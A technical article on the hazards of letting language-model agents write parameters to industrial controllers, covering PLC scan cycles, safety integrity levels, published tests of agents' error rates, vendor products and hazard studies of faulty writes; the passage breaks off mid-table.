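# Language-model agents that change parameters in industrial controllers: hazards, approvals and safety standards

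## Programmable logic controllers, their parameters and the layers that keep a plant safe

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that controls a machine or part of a process. It reads sensors, runs a program, and drives motors, valves and heaters. Engineers rarely change the program once the plant is running, but people adjust the stored values it uses every day, such as the temperature to hold, the speed of a belt or how many minutes a mixer turns. These values are called plant parameters, and a command from outside the controller that changes one is called a write.

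People have written values to controllers from screens and keyboards for decades, and ordinary software does so too. Language-model agents are a newer source of these writes. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls software tools, receives the results and acts again. Each tool call is a structured request to run a particular function with particular arguments, such as "write value" with the arguments "oven 3, temperature" and "85". The model produces only the request, and conventional software carries it out. If the function writes to a controller, a sentence that somebody typed can change the temperature of an oven.

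The danger of changing a controller parameter depends on which parameter it is and which safeguards would still work if the new value were wrong. Engineers developed most of the vocabulary for describing both long before language models existed.

### The scan cycle

The control loop is the basic unit of industrial control. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology (computers that act on physical equipment). A sensor sends a measurement to the controller, which uses its control algorithm and a setpoint to calculate a response, then sends that response to an actuator such as a valve or motor. The setpoint is the value the loop tries to hold, such as 80 °C in a heated tank.

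A PLC runs its loops in a repeating cycle. Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a manual for S7-1500 controllers, divides each cycle into three steps. The controller copies the state of its inputs into a memory area, runs the program, and copies the results to its outputs. In the manual's example, a cycle takes between 7 and 12 milliseconds. If a cycle exceeds the default limit of 150 milliseconds, the controller calls an error routine. It stops if the engineer has not loaded this routine, or if the cycle is still running after another 150 milliseconds.

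Copying the inputs adds some delay, but it lets the program work from one snapshot of the plant for the whole pass. With a program that takes 10 milliseconds to run, a change at an input reaches the output after 12 to 26 milliseconds, according to Siemens' *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time" via process image*.

Parameters instead sit in the controller's memory, where an outside write changes them directly, and the program reads them when it reaches the instruction that uses them. Much of this traffic runs over OPC UA, a vendor-independent communication standard through which software reads and writes controller values. *Data access from OPC UA to the logic is not synchronised*, a customer note from the drive manufacturer Lenze, states that OPC UA has no input and output image of the kind just described. CODESYS, a programming system for controllers, runs its OPC UA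 server in the background at a lower priority than the control program. The two can also run in parallel, and the CODESYS documentation warns that data can then become inconsistent, though it guarantees consistency for some kinds of access. On the S7-1500, communication tasks have a higher priority than the main program and interrupt it.

This matters little for a single number, because the next pass, about ten milliseconds later, uses the new value. It matters more when two numbers belong together. If software writes a new temperature and then a new holding time, the program may run with the new temperature and the old time. This mismatch lasts milliseconds if both writes succeed, but if the second one fails, it lasts until somebody notices.

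### What an outside write can change

A write that corrects a label on a screen can look almost the same, technically, as one that raises a shutdown temperature, but their consequences differ. The examples below are for a heated tank.

| Stored item | Example | Effect of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Display text | The tank's name on the operator's screen | None in the process, but an operator may act on the wrong tank |
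| Setpoint | Hold 80 °C | The loop drives the process to the wrong state |
| Tuning constant | How strongly the heater responds to a deviation | The loop reacts sluggishly or swings around its setpoint, perhaps only at the next disturbance |
| Alarm limit | Warn the operator at 90 °C | None until the temperature rises, and then the warning comes late or not at all |
| Interlock condition | The heater may run only while the pump runs | The program permits a combination that the designers had excluded |
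| Trip limit | Shut the heater down at 100 °C | The shutdown comes too late or not at all |
| The program | The logic itself | Any of the above |

The ranking is rough, because a bad setpoint in a reactor can do far more harm than a bad interlock on a conveyor. NIST also notes that engineers nest control loops, so that one loop computes the setpoint of the next. A single write to the top loop can then affect several loops below it.

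The table does not show that some errors are easier to notice than others. A wrong setpoint shows up on the trend display, often within minutes. With a wrong alarm limit, interlock condition or trip limit, the plant runs exactly as before but has less protection. An agent that checks its change by reading the temperature would find nothing wrong in those cases.

### The plant network and the people on it

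Engineers usually draw a plant's computers as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, describes the levels as follows.

| Level | What sits there |
|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators |
| 1 | Local controllers, including PLCs |
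| 2 | Local supervision: operator screens and supervisory control systems |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision: production management systems and historians, the databases of past process values |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks |

According to CISA, language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An agent that writes parameters must either access level 1 from there or be installed at a lower level.

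According to NIST, supervisory computers in larger plants routinely send setpoints to the controllers below them. A setpoint of 85 is the same number whether an operator, an optimisation program or an agent chose it.

Siemens' *Communication* (2023) lists several ways to connect to a controller, including one for the engineering tool (commissioning, testing and diagnostics), one for operator panels (control and monitoring), and an OPC UA server for exchanging data with other software. Operators run the plant shift by shift from the panels and mostly change setpoints. Process engineers adjust tuning constants and alarm limits. Maintenance staff calibrate sensors, and they bypass devices to test them. Anyone who changes the program uses the engineering tool. Plants divide this work differently, and in a small plant the same person may do all of it.

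OPC UA access has to be enabled deliberately. On the S7-1500, the engineer activates the server and then ticks a checkbox for each variable that outside software may reach (Siemens, 2019). Access rights can also differ by user. Process-Informatik's *S7 OPC-UA Server* (2021), a handbook for a separate server product, gives the example of one user group that sees and controls every machine and another that sees only the machines in its own area.

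Access rights of this kind control who may reach which variable, but not whether a value such as 85 or 850 is sensible. Today a trained person makes that judgement, helped by any range limits the designer set on the screen's entry field. A write that bypasses the screen also bypasses those limits, unless the controller's program repeats them.

### The basic control system and the safety system

The controllers, screens and supervisory software that run the process in normal operation form the basic control system. Where the process could seriously hurt people, plants add a safety system with separate sensors, logic and final elements, such as valves or circuit breakers. The safety system brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, called the trip limit. Its logic runs in a safety controller, which is built and certified for safety functions and whose parameters follow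 stricter rules.

*Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017), a set of training slides from the automation company Honeywell, orders the layers by the process value at which each one acts. The basic control system normally keeps the value within a band. If the value rises above that band, an alarm alerts the operator to act. If it rises further, the safety system shuts the process down automatically, and above that level a mechanical device takes over. In the tank example, a mistaken setpoint of 120 °C would take the temperature past the alarm at 90 °C and trigger the automatic shutdown at 100 °C. A mistaken setpoint of 95 °C would set off the alarm but could hold the temperature below the shutdown limit indefinitely, so correcting it would depend entirely on the operator.

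The process industries (chemicals, refining, oil and gas, paper, power) design safety systems to the IEC 61511 standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the first edition, from 2003. The standard's publisher, IEC (2026), now lists the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment. The parent standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety systems in all industries. The 61508 Association expects a third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the first part.

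In the 2003 text, functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on the safety system and the other protection layers working correctly. A protection layer is "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". Examples include a relief valve, a generously sized vessel, the safety system itself and an emergency plan. Because layers must be independent, a safeguard deserves full credit only if it can stop the hazardous event by itself, regardless of the event's cause or the state of the other safeguards.

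The basic control system counts for little under this test. Designers may treat it as a protection layer, but unless they build it to the safety standard, they must claim a risk reduction below a factor of 10. They also may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is about once in eleven years. The standard also notes that part of the basic control system may have started the event. For example, if an agent writes a wrong value through the controller that also holds the alarm limit, the alarm may not reliably detect the error.

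For the same reason, the standard requires a basic control system that does not meet it to be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. If the two systems share a sensor or valve, the designer has to analyse that arrangement specifically, because a single failure could create the danger and disable the response to it. Older safety systems had no connection to the control system, but NIST describes a newer kind, the integrated control and safety system, in which the two communicate and may share one device. People tend to assume the systems are physically separate, so this should be checked at each plant.

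### Probability of failure on demand and the integrity levels

A demand is a process event that requires the safety system to respond. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard fails when a demand occurs. A PFD of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred demands, and therefore a hundredfold reduction in risk. The standards group safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the PFD bands from the current IEC 61511, and the matching risk reduction is added here.

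| Level | PFD, low demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Level 4 is rare in the process industries, and the 2003 text tells designers to avoid it where they reasonably can. Many useful functions fall below level 1, typically alarms and interlocks in ordinary controllers. HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, wants its inspectors to make sure companies manage those adequately too.

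A level belongs to the whole function, from sensor to valve. Lundteigen and colleagues work through a function with one pressure sensor, one logic unit and one valve, using invented but realistic failure rates. The rates count only dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test or a demand reveals them. Such a failure goes unnoticed for half a test interval on average, so that

PFD ≈ (λ_sensor + λ_logic + λ_valve) × τ / 2

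where each λ is a failure rate per hour and τ is the time between tests in hours. The three rates are 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. With a test once a year (8,760 hours) the PFD comes to about 0.018, which is level 1. With a test every 2,439 hours it is 0.005, level 2. The logic unit accounts for about a fortieth of the total, so a certified safety controller on its own proves rather little about the function.

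The formula covers only random hardware failures. IEC 61511 treats systematic failures separately. These come from mistakes in specification, design, software or operation, and engineers cannot predict them statistically. A wrongly entered trip limit is a systematic failure, so the calculated PFD stays at 0.005 even though the function fails to trip on every demand that does not reach the wrong limit.

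### One demand a year

In the current standard, a function works in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation.

The boundary follows from the arithmetic. When demands are rare, the accident rate is the demand rate times the PFD. A function with a PFD of 0.01, a yearly test and one demand every five years therefore leads to an accident about once in 500 years. If demands come monthly instead, the same multiplication gives an accident every eight years. That is too pessimistic, because the function cannot miss demands before it has broken. By the formula above, a PFD of 0.01 with a yearly test corresponds to 0.02 dangerous failures a year. With monthly demands, nearly every such failure is followed by a demand before the next test, so an accident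 happens about once in 50 years. The accident rate then depends mainly on the failure rate, which is why the table has a per-hour column. Analog Devices, a chip maker, points out that the two scales agree at one demand per 10,000 hours, a little over a year. At that demand rate, a PFD of 0.1 gives 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper edge of level 1 in both columns.

For high-demand functions, which fall between the clear cases, the standard permits either the probability of failure on demand (PFD) or the failure rate per hour as the measure. Lundteigen and colleagues complain that it offers no guidance on which to choose. In their example of a flare system, designers who use PFD need level 2 at two demands a year and level 3 at twenty, while the required failure rate per hour stays the same. A level 2 function must also tolerate one hardware fault in high-demand mode, a requirement that does not apply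 in low-demand mode.

The demand rate depends on the plant and how people run it, so whoever chooses the setpoints affects it. In the monthly example, accidents became ten times as frequent although nobody had changed the safety system. An agent whose setpoints repeatedly pushed the temperature to the trip point would also raise the expected accident frequency, even if the trip had worked every time so far. Designers have to record the demand rate they assumed, and its sources, in the safety system's specification, so a plant that plans to let an agent write setpoints can look up the rate it would have to stay below.

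## How a language-model agent changes a value in a controller

*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete route by which an agent's setpoint reaches a controller. The researchers, at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, wanted operators to talk or type to a machine instead of working through menus on a touch panel. They built a demonstrator around a Siemens S7-1500 controller, tried five language models on it, and then applied the design to a machine that sprays a coating onto bundles of wire.

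### From the request to the controller

Take the heated tank again, with its setpoint at 80 °C. An operator types "Reduce the temperature by 10 %". In Hofmann and colleagues' design, the request goes through these steps:

1. A program on a workstation sends the request to the model together with the system prompt, a fixed text that sets out the model's task. The prompt lists every variable within reach, with its name, its address on the controller's OPC UA server and its data type. The entry for the temperature might consist of the name "temperature", the address "ns=4;i=12" and the type Int16, a whole number. The prompt also contains the network address of each machine's server and any login data.
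2. The model picks one of three tools and fills in the arguments. For this request it should pick the tool for relative changes, with the temperature's address, the amount −10 and the unit "percent".
3. An ordinary Python function receives the arguments. It connects to the controller as an OPC UA client, reads 80, works out 72 and writes 72.
4. The controller stores the new number, and its program uses it on the next pass.
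5. The function's result goes back to the model, which can call another tool or reply to the operator. It can, for example, read the variable back to check that the new value arrived.

A spoken request adds speech recognition at the start and speech synthesis at the end.

The read-back detects a failed write, but not a wrong value that was written successfully. If the model left out the minus sign in step 2, the function would write 88 and the read-back would return 88. Only a comparison with the operator's own words would reveal the mistake, and in this design the model that made the mistake would also have to make the comparison. Reading back the setpoint also doesn't show the temperature of the tank, which may need half an hour to cool.

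For three of the five models, the tools ran on a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside software. Hofmann and colleagues favor this arrangement because every department can use the same three functions and keep only its own list of variables. One well-tested function is easier to maintain than many separately written ones, though a bug in it would affect every machine at once. Putting login data in a prompt is harder to justify, since a model can repeat anything it has received.

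### Why reading, writing and adjusting are separate tools

The read tool returns a variable's current value. The write tool replaces it, as in "Set temperature to 80 °C". The adjust tool changes it by an amount or a percentage.

The adjust tool does the arithmetic in a Python function, which returns the same correct result every time. A language model generates digits the way it generates any other text, and sometimes gets them wrong. In principle, it could still do the job with two tools, by reading 80, working out that 10% less is 72, and writing 72. Hofmann and colleagues expect that moving the arithmetic into the adjust tool will let smaller models do the job with less computing power.

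The model still has to decide whether the operator means a relative or an absolute change, in which direction, by how much and in what unit. Even a percentage can mislead when the function calculates correctly, because the result depends on the unit the controller stores. If a controller stores a tank's temperature as 80 °C, a 10% reduction gives 72 °C. If it stores the same temperature as 176 °F, a 10% reduction gives 158.4 °F, or about 70 °C.

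The adjust tool also has the drawback that repeating a call changes the plant again, whether the model repeats it or software retries it after a lost connection. Reducing 80 by 10% twice gives about 65, while writing 72 twice has the same effect as writing it once. Programmers call the write operation idempotent because repeating it changes nothing further.

### Fifty commands on five models

The demonstrator had four parameters: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Hofmann and colleagues tested three of OpenAI's proprietary models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano) and two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (GPT-oss 20b and Qwen3 32B). Another OpenAI model generated 50 commands, which the researchers reviewed. Fifteen commands changed one parameter, fifteen changed two, ten changed three and ten changed all four. The commands were terse, such as "Add +10 speed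 and +5°C".

The researchers logged all four values after each command. They counted a command as correct only if every value matched the expected one, and they counted a question back to the user as an error.

| Model | Correct out of 50 | What happened in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 (96%) | One sign error, and one command with both a sign error and a repeated execution |
| GPT-5 mini | 49 (98%) | One request for confirmation |
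| GPT-5 nano | 48 (96%) | Two misread verbs |
| GPT-oss 20b | 45 (90%) | Four sign errors and one misused tool |
| Qwen3 32B | 45 (90%) | Three sign errors and two repeated executions |

Hofmann and colleagues' list of errors has 16 entries for 15 failed commands, because GPT-5's failure on the first command appears under two headings. In one of the 15, GPT-5 mini asked for confirmation and changed no values. The other 14 failed commands, 5.6% of the 250 given, changed values wrongly.

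The nine sign errors mostly come from a missing minus sign. For "Reduce speed by 10 and write 'Reset' in tf2" (the second text field), GPT-5 passed the adjust tool 10 instead of −10, and the speed went up. The motor ended up running 20 units faster than the operator wanted, a difference of twice the requested change. A request to raise a value has no minus sign to omit, so the error rate among requests to lower a value must be well above the overall rate. In a plant, people often lower a value because it has become too high, and omitting the minus sign would raise it further.

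Three entries concern repeated execution. For "Increase speed by 20 and set tf2 = 'Done'", Qwen3 ran both tools twice. The second write to the text field changed nothing, but the speed increase was not safe to repeat, because the second call added another 20. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that the model misinterpreted the tool's result when it appeared in the message history.

GPT-5 nano misread the verb in two commands. One was "Drop motorspeed 5 and tf1 = 'Empty'", for which the model set the speed to 5 instead of lowering it by 5. The command lacks the word "by", so a person might have been unsure of its meaning.

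Only GPT-oss misused a tool, and it did so once, on the command "Adjust motorspeed to 30 and reduce temperature by 100". It called the adjust tool with 30, which raised the speed by 30 instead of setting it to 30. The tool has the same name as the verb in the command, which probably contributed to the error.

So the wrong changes came from changing a value in the wrong direction, repeating a change, or confusing relative and absolute changes. Separate tools for raising and lowering a value, each accepting only positive amounts, might prevent some of these errors. The model could no longer forget a minus sign, although it could still pick the wrong tool. Hofmann and colleagues tested only one set of three tools, so their experiment can't show how many arithmetic errors the adjust tool prevented, or whether it prevented more errors than the model made with it.

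### What the percentages leave out

GPT-5 mini's one "error" was to respond to command 48 with a question instead of a change. Three of the other four models got that command wrong. GPT-5 nano misread the verb, and both open-weight models got the sign wrong. A question was therefore a sensible response, and most plants would prefer it to a guess. If the score counted only wrong changes, GPT-5 mini would have no errors. One command is worth two percentage points, so the ranking of the three OpenAI models means very little.

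Commands that asked for more changes were not clearly harder. If the commands were ordered by difficulty, as the quoted ones suggest, requests for one change failed 4 times in 75 attempts, requests for three changes failed once in 50, and requests for all four failed 5 times in 50. Command 48 alone accounts for four of those last five failures. GPT-5, the most capable model in the test, failed on the first command.

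The scoring also understates the effect an error would have in a plant. The commands ran as one sequence, so a wrong value could persist into later commands, but a later command still counted as correct if the model carried out that step properly. For example, suppose the speed is 100 and the operator asks for 10 less, but the model adds 10, which gives 110. The operator then asks for 20 more, and the speed rises to 130 instead of the intended 110. This counts as one error, but the speed is wrong after both commands and stays wrong until somebody sets an absolute value.

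Choosing the right variable was easy in this test because there were only four, all on one controller, and three had quite different names. A real plant can have thousands of variables, many with names that differ by one digit. The demonstrator also wasn't connected to an industrial process. Some test commands were to set a temperature to 0 or reduce a value by 100, and Hofmann and colleagues describe nothing in the setup that would have rejected them.

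Models released since the researchers' tests may make fewer of these errors. The kinds of error are probably more useful to an engineer than the percentages, because any agent that uses similar tools could make them.

### The same design on a spray-coating machine

The researchers then moved the design to a working machine, on which a robot arm guides a spray head along a bundle of wires and coats it with polymer. The adjustable parameters include coating length, application speed, nozzle distance and two pressures. Each parameter has four variables: a minimum, a maximum, the current state and the input. An agent can therefore look up the permitted range before it writes a value. Hofmann and colleagues do not describe any requirement that it do so, or report whether the function or the controller refuses a value outside the range.

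Another text variable starts whole sequences, such as wiping the nozzle or applying a coating. For the request "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed", the model produced one call that raised the application speed by 20% and another that wrote "Apply Coating" into the text variable. The controller matched this text to a sequence and sent a job number to the robot's own control system, and the robot started work. Meanwhile, the model received the results of the two calls and a second system prompt, and generated a spoken reply saying that it had increased the speed and started the process.

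The model writes that reply while the robot is still working, so it confirms the commands but not the coating. To check on the job, the model can read a separate feedback variable, where the controller writes status and failure messages. If the speed change failed but the start command succeeded, the robot would coat the wires at the old speed.

Hofmann and colleagues provide photographs and a video of this machine but no accuracy figures. The demonstrator's accuracy of 90 to 98% does not apply to this machine because the two setups differ too much. The language model is different and much smaller: Qwen3-VL 8B, which runs locally on a single graphics card. The requests and parameter names are mostly German. Users speak their requests instead of typing them as they did with the demonstrator, and the speech-recognition model that transcribes them can make errors. If it transcribed "fifteen"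 as "fifty", the language model would receive a clear request for fifty.

### Variables, skills and programs

The text variable that starts a coating run gives the agent a different kind of access from the variable that holds a pressure. The agent can start the sequence but cannot control the individual movements, which an engineer programmed beforehand. Researchers call such a ready-made operation a skill. A third kind of access would let an agent write new control logic and load it into the controller.

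| Access | What the agent sends | What limits the effect | Characteristic mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw variable | A value for an address | The data type, and any range check an engineer has added | A wrong number in the right place |
| Machine skill | The name of an operation, with arguments | The engineer's program for that operation | A proper operation at the wrong moment, or many times over |
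| Program download | New control logic | The compiler, which checks form and not purpose | Any of the above, plus logic that fails only in rare situations |

In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, Xia (2026) places a digital twin between the agent and the machine. A digital twin is a software model that stays synchronised with the physical equipment. The twin gives the agent a description of the plant's current state and a set of services it can call. Conventional software turns the language model's text into a structured command for one of these services.

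Part of Xia's work concerns event-driven control, in which events in the plant, such as the arrival of a workpiece, prompt the agent's next step without anyone having to type a request. Xia reports high task executability and high command correctness across the case studies. Xia also acknowledges in the thesis that the method depends on a precise digital representation of the plant, that the models need a lot of computing power, and that safety-critical conditions still require a person.

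Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, point out that Xia's event-driven experiments tested only the prediction of single actions. This matters for jobs with many steps because errors accumulate. If an agent got each step right 98% of the time, independently, it would complete 18 steps without an error in about 70% of attempts. Whether the other 30% fail depends on whether the agent can notice an error and recover.

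Köhle and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich tested agents on whole jobs in a simulated factory. It was modelled on a real demonstration line, in which six modules around a hexagonal conveyor belt put wooden blocks on plates. Each module offers its skills as OPC UA methods, which are functions that outside software can call by name, such as "move plate", "insert" or "inspect". The agents cannot change a motor speed. Before each call to the language model, conventional software checks the state of the factory and removes every tool that would make no sense at that moment. For example, an agent can't inspect a plate until the plate is in the inspection module.

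The researchers compared three ways of organising the agents. In the first, a central agent (the orchestrator) delegates work to an agent for each module. In the second, the module agents communicate directly with each other. In the third, a single agent controls everything. All the agents used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, and the researchers ran every challenge ten times with each arrangement. The table gives the percentage of runs that delivered the order.

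| Challenge | Orchestrator | Agents talking directly | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary orders | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two orders at once | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| All blocks in one module defective | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Assembly module reports success but places no block | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Belt reports success but the plate stays put | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Mean of all nine challenges | 87 | 93 | 93 |

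Of the 270 runs, 24 failed, 23 of them in the three challenges with hidden faults. The agents often found a way round these faults, although nobody had programmed a response to them. In the challenge with defective blocks, the single agent switched to the other assembly module in all ten runs. The orchestrator mostly went back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out.

For a plant, the number of attempts may matter as much as the solve rate, which measures only whether the product came out at the end. The orchestrator's two successful runs with the defective blocks took 258 and 292 tool calls, for an order that needs 18 if the agent already knows about the fault. In a simulation, the extra calls use minutes and computing power. On real equipment, many of them would move a machine, and some of those movements would be repeated because something was already wrong.

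Skills therefore rule out a sign error on a motor speed but not needless repetition. They also depend on accurate information about the factory's current state. Köhle and colleagues gave each agent an up-to-date summary of where every plate was. Without it, the single agent's mean solve rate fell from 93% to 88%, and its solve rate on the belt fault fell from 40% to 20%. In the simulation, the summary comes directly from the simulated factory. A real plant would have to build it from sensor data, and sensors can fail too. Köhle and colleagues list sensor noise among the things they have not tested.

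They also suggest that the agents could instead work out a sequence of calls in the simulation. The simulation would confirm that the sequence produces the right product, and an engineer would review and approve it before it went to the real machines. The finished sequence would be an ordinary program that behaves the same way every time, but it would lose the ability to work around unforeseen faults, which was the main reason for putting agents in charge of live machines.

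Agents that write control programs need this kind of review even more, because a mistake can have no visible effect at first. Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, an article on an automation engineer's blog, describes a test project in which the engineer deliberately changed the rule for starting a conveyor motor from "start and not stop" to "start and stop". The faulty line is valid code, so a compiler would not flag it. Somebody will soon notice that this motor fails to start, but a missing "not" in an interlock could stay hidden until the interlock had to act.

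### What vendors offer at the end of 2026

Rockwell Automation and Siemens have put their language-model agents mainly into engineering software, where an engineer works on a project containing the program, the operator screens and the device settings. Edits to the project do not affect the plant until somebody loads them into the controller.

Rockwell Automation (2026) announced FactoryTalk Conductor on 21 October and plans to sell it from the first quarter of 2027. An engineer describes a task in plain language, and the software coordinates several agents and programs to carry it out. At launch it will work with Studio 5000 Logix Designer, the programming tool for Rockwell's controllers, and with software that emulates controllers, simulates machines and builds operator screens. Rockwell says these tools cover design, development, simulation and testing. It plans to link Conductor to its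 historian, production-management and maintenance software later.

It is unclear from the announcement whether an agent can load a change into a running controller. Engineers use Logix Designer to load programs as well as write them, so a buyer should ask. In a release the next day, Rockwell Automation wrote that it wants agents to take on more complex work while engineers "remain responsible for oversight, validation and critical decisions". iProUP, an Argentine business site, similarly reported from Rockwell's trade fair that agents propose changes to a controller's program, and engineers test them on a digital twin and authorise each one. These accounts describe how people should use the product. Confirmation that the software blocks a download without an engineer's consent would be more reassuring.

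A proposed change can be only a few steps from a download to the controller. Packaging World's *Rockwell Automation's FactoryTalk Design Studio Adds Generative AI Copilot* (2024) describes an earlier Rockwell assistant that generates control code. The engineer can then tell it in one sentence which controller the code is for, and the assistant adds the code to that controller's default task. This seems to assign the code within the project rather than download it to a live machine, though the article isn't entirely clear.

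Siemens sells the Eigen Engineering Agent, which works inside TIA Portal, its engineering software. According to Siemens, the agent writes controller code, builds operator screens and configures devices, then checks its output against the project's requirements and revises it until it is ready for an engineer to review. More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot. The work it completes is still an engineering project, though Siemens advertises the product as a move from AI that makes suggestions to AI that completes work. According to Antomatix, Siemens warns that the generated controller code may contain errors of form or meaning and that engineers must check it.

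Siemens' product page *Eigen Engineering Agent* lists reading and writing the parameters of single-axis drives, the power electronics that run individual motors, among the agent's functions. An engineer can supply the values in a spreadsheet or in answer to prompts. Siemens lists this function under configuration and does not specify whether the agent writes the values only to the project or also to a drive already in service.

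Siemens does connect AI to running controllers in another product. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* (2026) reports that AI models on Siemens industrial computers can exchange data with S7 controllers in real time, for example to control motion. The article doesn't describe these as language models. A model trained to calculate one motion value poses a narrower problem than an agent that chooses among tools and variables.

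Siemens began with an assistant that advises operators. *Siemens entwickelt Copilot für Automatisierungstechniker*, a 2024 article on the German site silicon.de, describes its use on soldering machines at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, where it explains fault codes in plain language and suggests remedies for the operator to carry out. In a 2025 Help Net Security interview, *How AI agents reshape industrial automation and risk management*, Siemens' Michael Metzler advised plants to introduce agents in phases, starting with non-critical processes.

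None of these sources describes a Rockwell or Siemens product in which a language-model agent changes setpoints in a running plant on its own. Plants could still be doing this, because they don't need a vendor's product for it. Hofmann and colleagues have published their functions, commands and logs, and the agent for their coating machine uses a freely available model running on one graphics card. An engineer could build something similar with a controller whose OPC UA server is switched on, and the agent could change only the variables ticked for outside access.

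## How a wrong value becomes a dangerous plant state

Before an engineer lets an agent change a variable, someone should work out how the plant would respond to a wrong value. Process plants already have a method for this, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

### The agent as a cause in a hazard study

IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) describes how these studies are done. A team of specialists divides the plant into parts and writes down what the designers intended each part to do. A part can be a vessel, a single signal in a control system or one step in a procedure. The team then combines each part's properties with a list of guide words. For example, "more" and "temperature" give the deviation "temperature too high". For each credible deviation, the team looks for causes and consequences.

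In a hazard study of a heated vessel, the causes of "temperature too high" might include a stuck steam valve, a failed sensor and an operator who mistypes a setpoint. If an agent can change the plant's parameters, the study team has to add the agent's writes to this list. A stuck valve affects one vessel, but an agent with write access to forty variables can cause deviations in all forty, perhaps within hours of each other. The agent may also have access to the safeguards. If it can raise the alarm limit, the team can't count the alarm as protection against the agent.

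The team can also study the write itself. Its intent might be "lower the setpoint of vessel 3 from 80 °C to 70 °C, once, before the operator adds the next ingredient". The value, the variable, the timing and the number of executions can each be wrong. IEC's example lists include "more", "less", "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late", but not "twice". A team may add guide words before the examination starts, and for an agent it should add "twice", because Hofmann and colleagues saw models run a tool twice.

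| Guide word | Faulty write | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More | A conveyor's speed goes to 50 metres per minute instead of 15 | Heavy boxes slide off at the first bend |
| Less | A reactor's cooling water goes to 4 litres per minute instead of 40 | The reaction produces heat faster than the water removes it |
| Reverse | A vessel's setpoint goes up by 10 °C instead of down | The next ingredient goes into a vessel that is too hot |
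| Other than | The new temperature for oven 3 goes to oven 4 | Oven 4 scorches its load, and oven 3 stays as it was |
| Too early | A mixer goes to full speed before the liquid has wetted the powder | A cloud of combustible dust fills the mixer |
| Too late | A dryer's temperature comes down ten minutes after the product has dried | The dry product overheats and may catch fire |
| Twice | A command to add 20 litres of acid runs two times | The mixture corrodes the pipes downstream |
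| Not at all | A press keeps the force for thick parts when thin ones arrive | The tool breaks and throws fragments |

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first defines the losses and hazards to prevent, then models how the parts of the system control one another. Next, the analyst considers whether a hazard could follow if each command is missing, is given, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough. Duration is a useful addition to the table. If an operator asks for a higher temperature "for the next hour", the higher value could still be in place the next morning because nothing prompted the agent to change it back.

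Any such study depends on how well the team understands the software. Brazendale and Lloyd, in *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*, retell an accident at a chemical reactor. The programmers had instructions that, if an alarm occurred, the computer should sound it and leave all control variables unchanged. The computer received a low-oil signal from a gearbox just after a reactant had gone into the reactor. It froze the controls, which kept the cooling water at a low flow. While the operators investigated the oil signal, the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

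The plant had a HAZOP at the design stage, but the safety engineer Trevor Kletz found that the people involved did not understand what went on inside the computer. The programmers were also unsure whether keeping the variables "as they were" meant holding the cooling valve still or holding the temperature steady. A reactor that has just received a reactant may need the valve to open to keep its temperature steady. An operator who tells an agent to "keep everything as it is" gives it the same ambiguous instruction.

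### "Lower by 10" on a heated vessel

In this example, a vessel has a setpoint of 80 °C, a normal range of 70 to 90 °C, an alarm at 95 °C and a trip at 110 °C. These limits are higher than those of the tank in the earlier examples. The vessel warms by 1 °C per minute, and the operator is about to add an ingredient that starts to decompose at 85 °C. The operator tells the agent to lower the temperature by 10.

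| What the tool does | New setpoint | What the plant's limits reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers by 10, once | 70 °C | Nothing, and the value is correct |
| Raises by 10, once | 90 °C | Nothing, because 90 is still in the normal range |
| Raises by 10, twice | 100 °C | An alarm when the temperature passes 95, but no trip |
| Lowers by 10, twice | 60 °C | Nothing, unless the vessel also has a low alarm |

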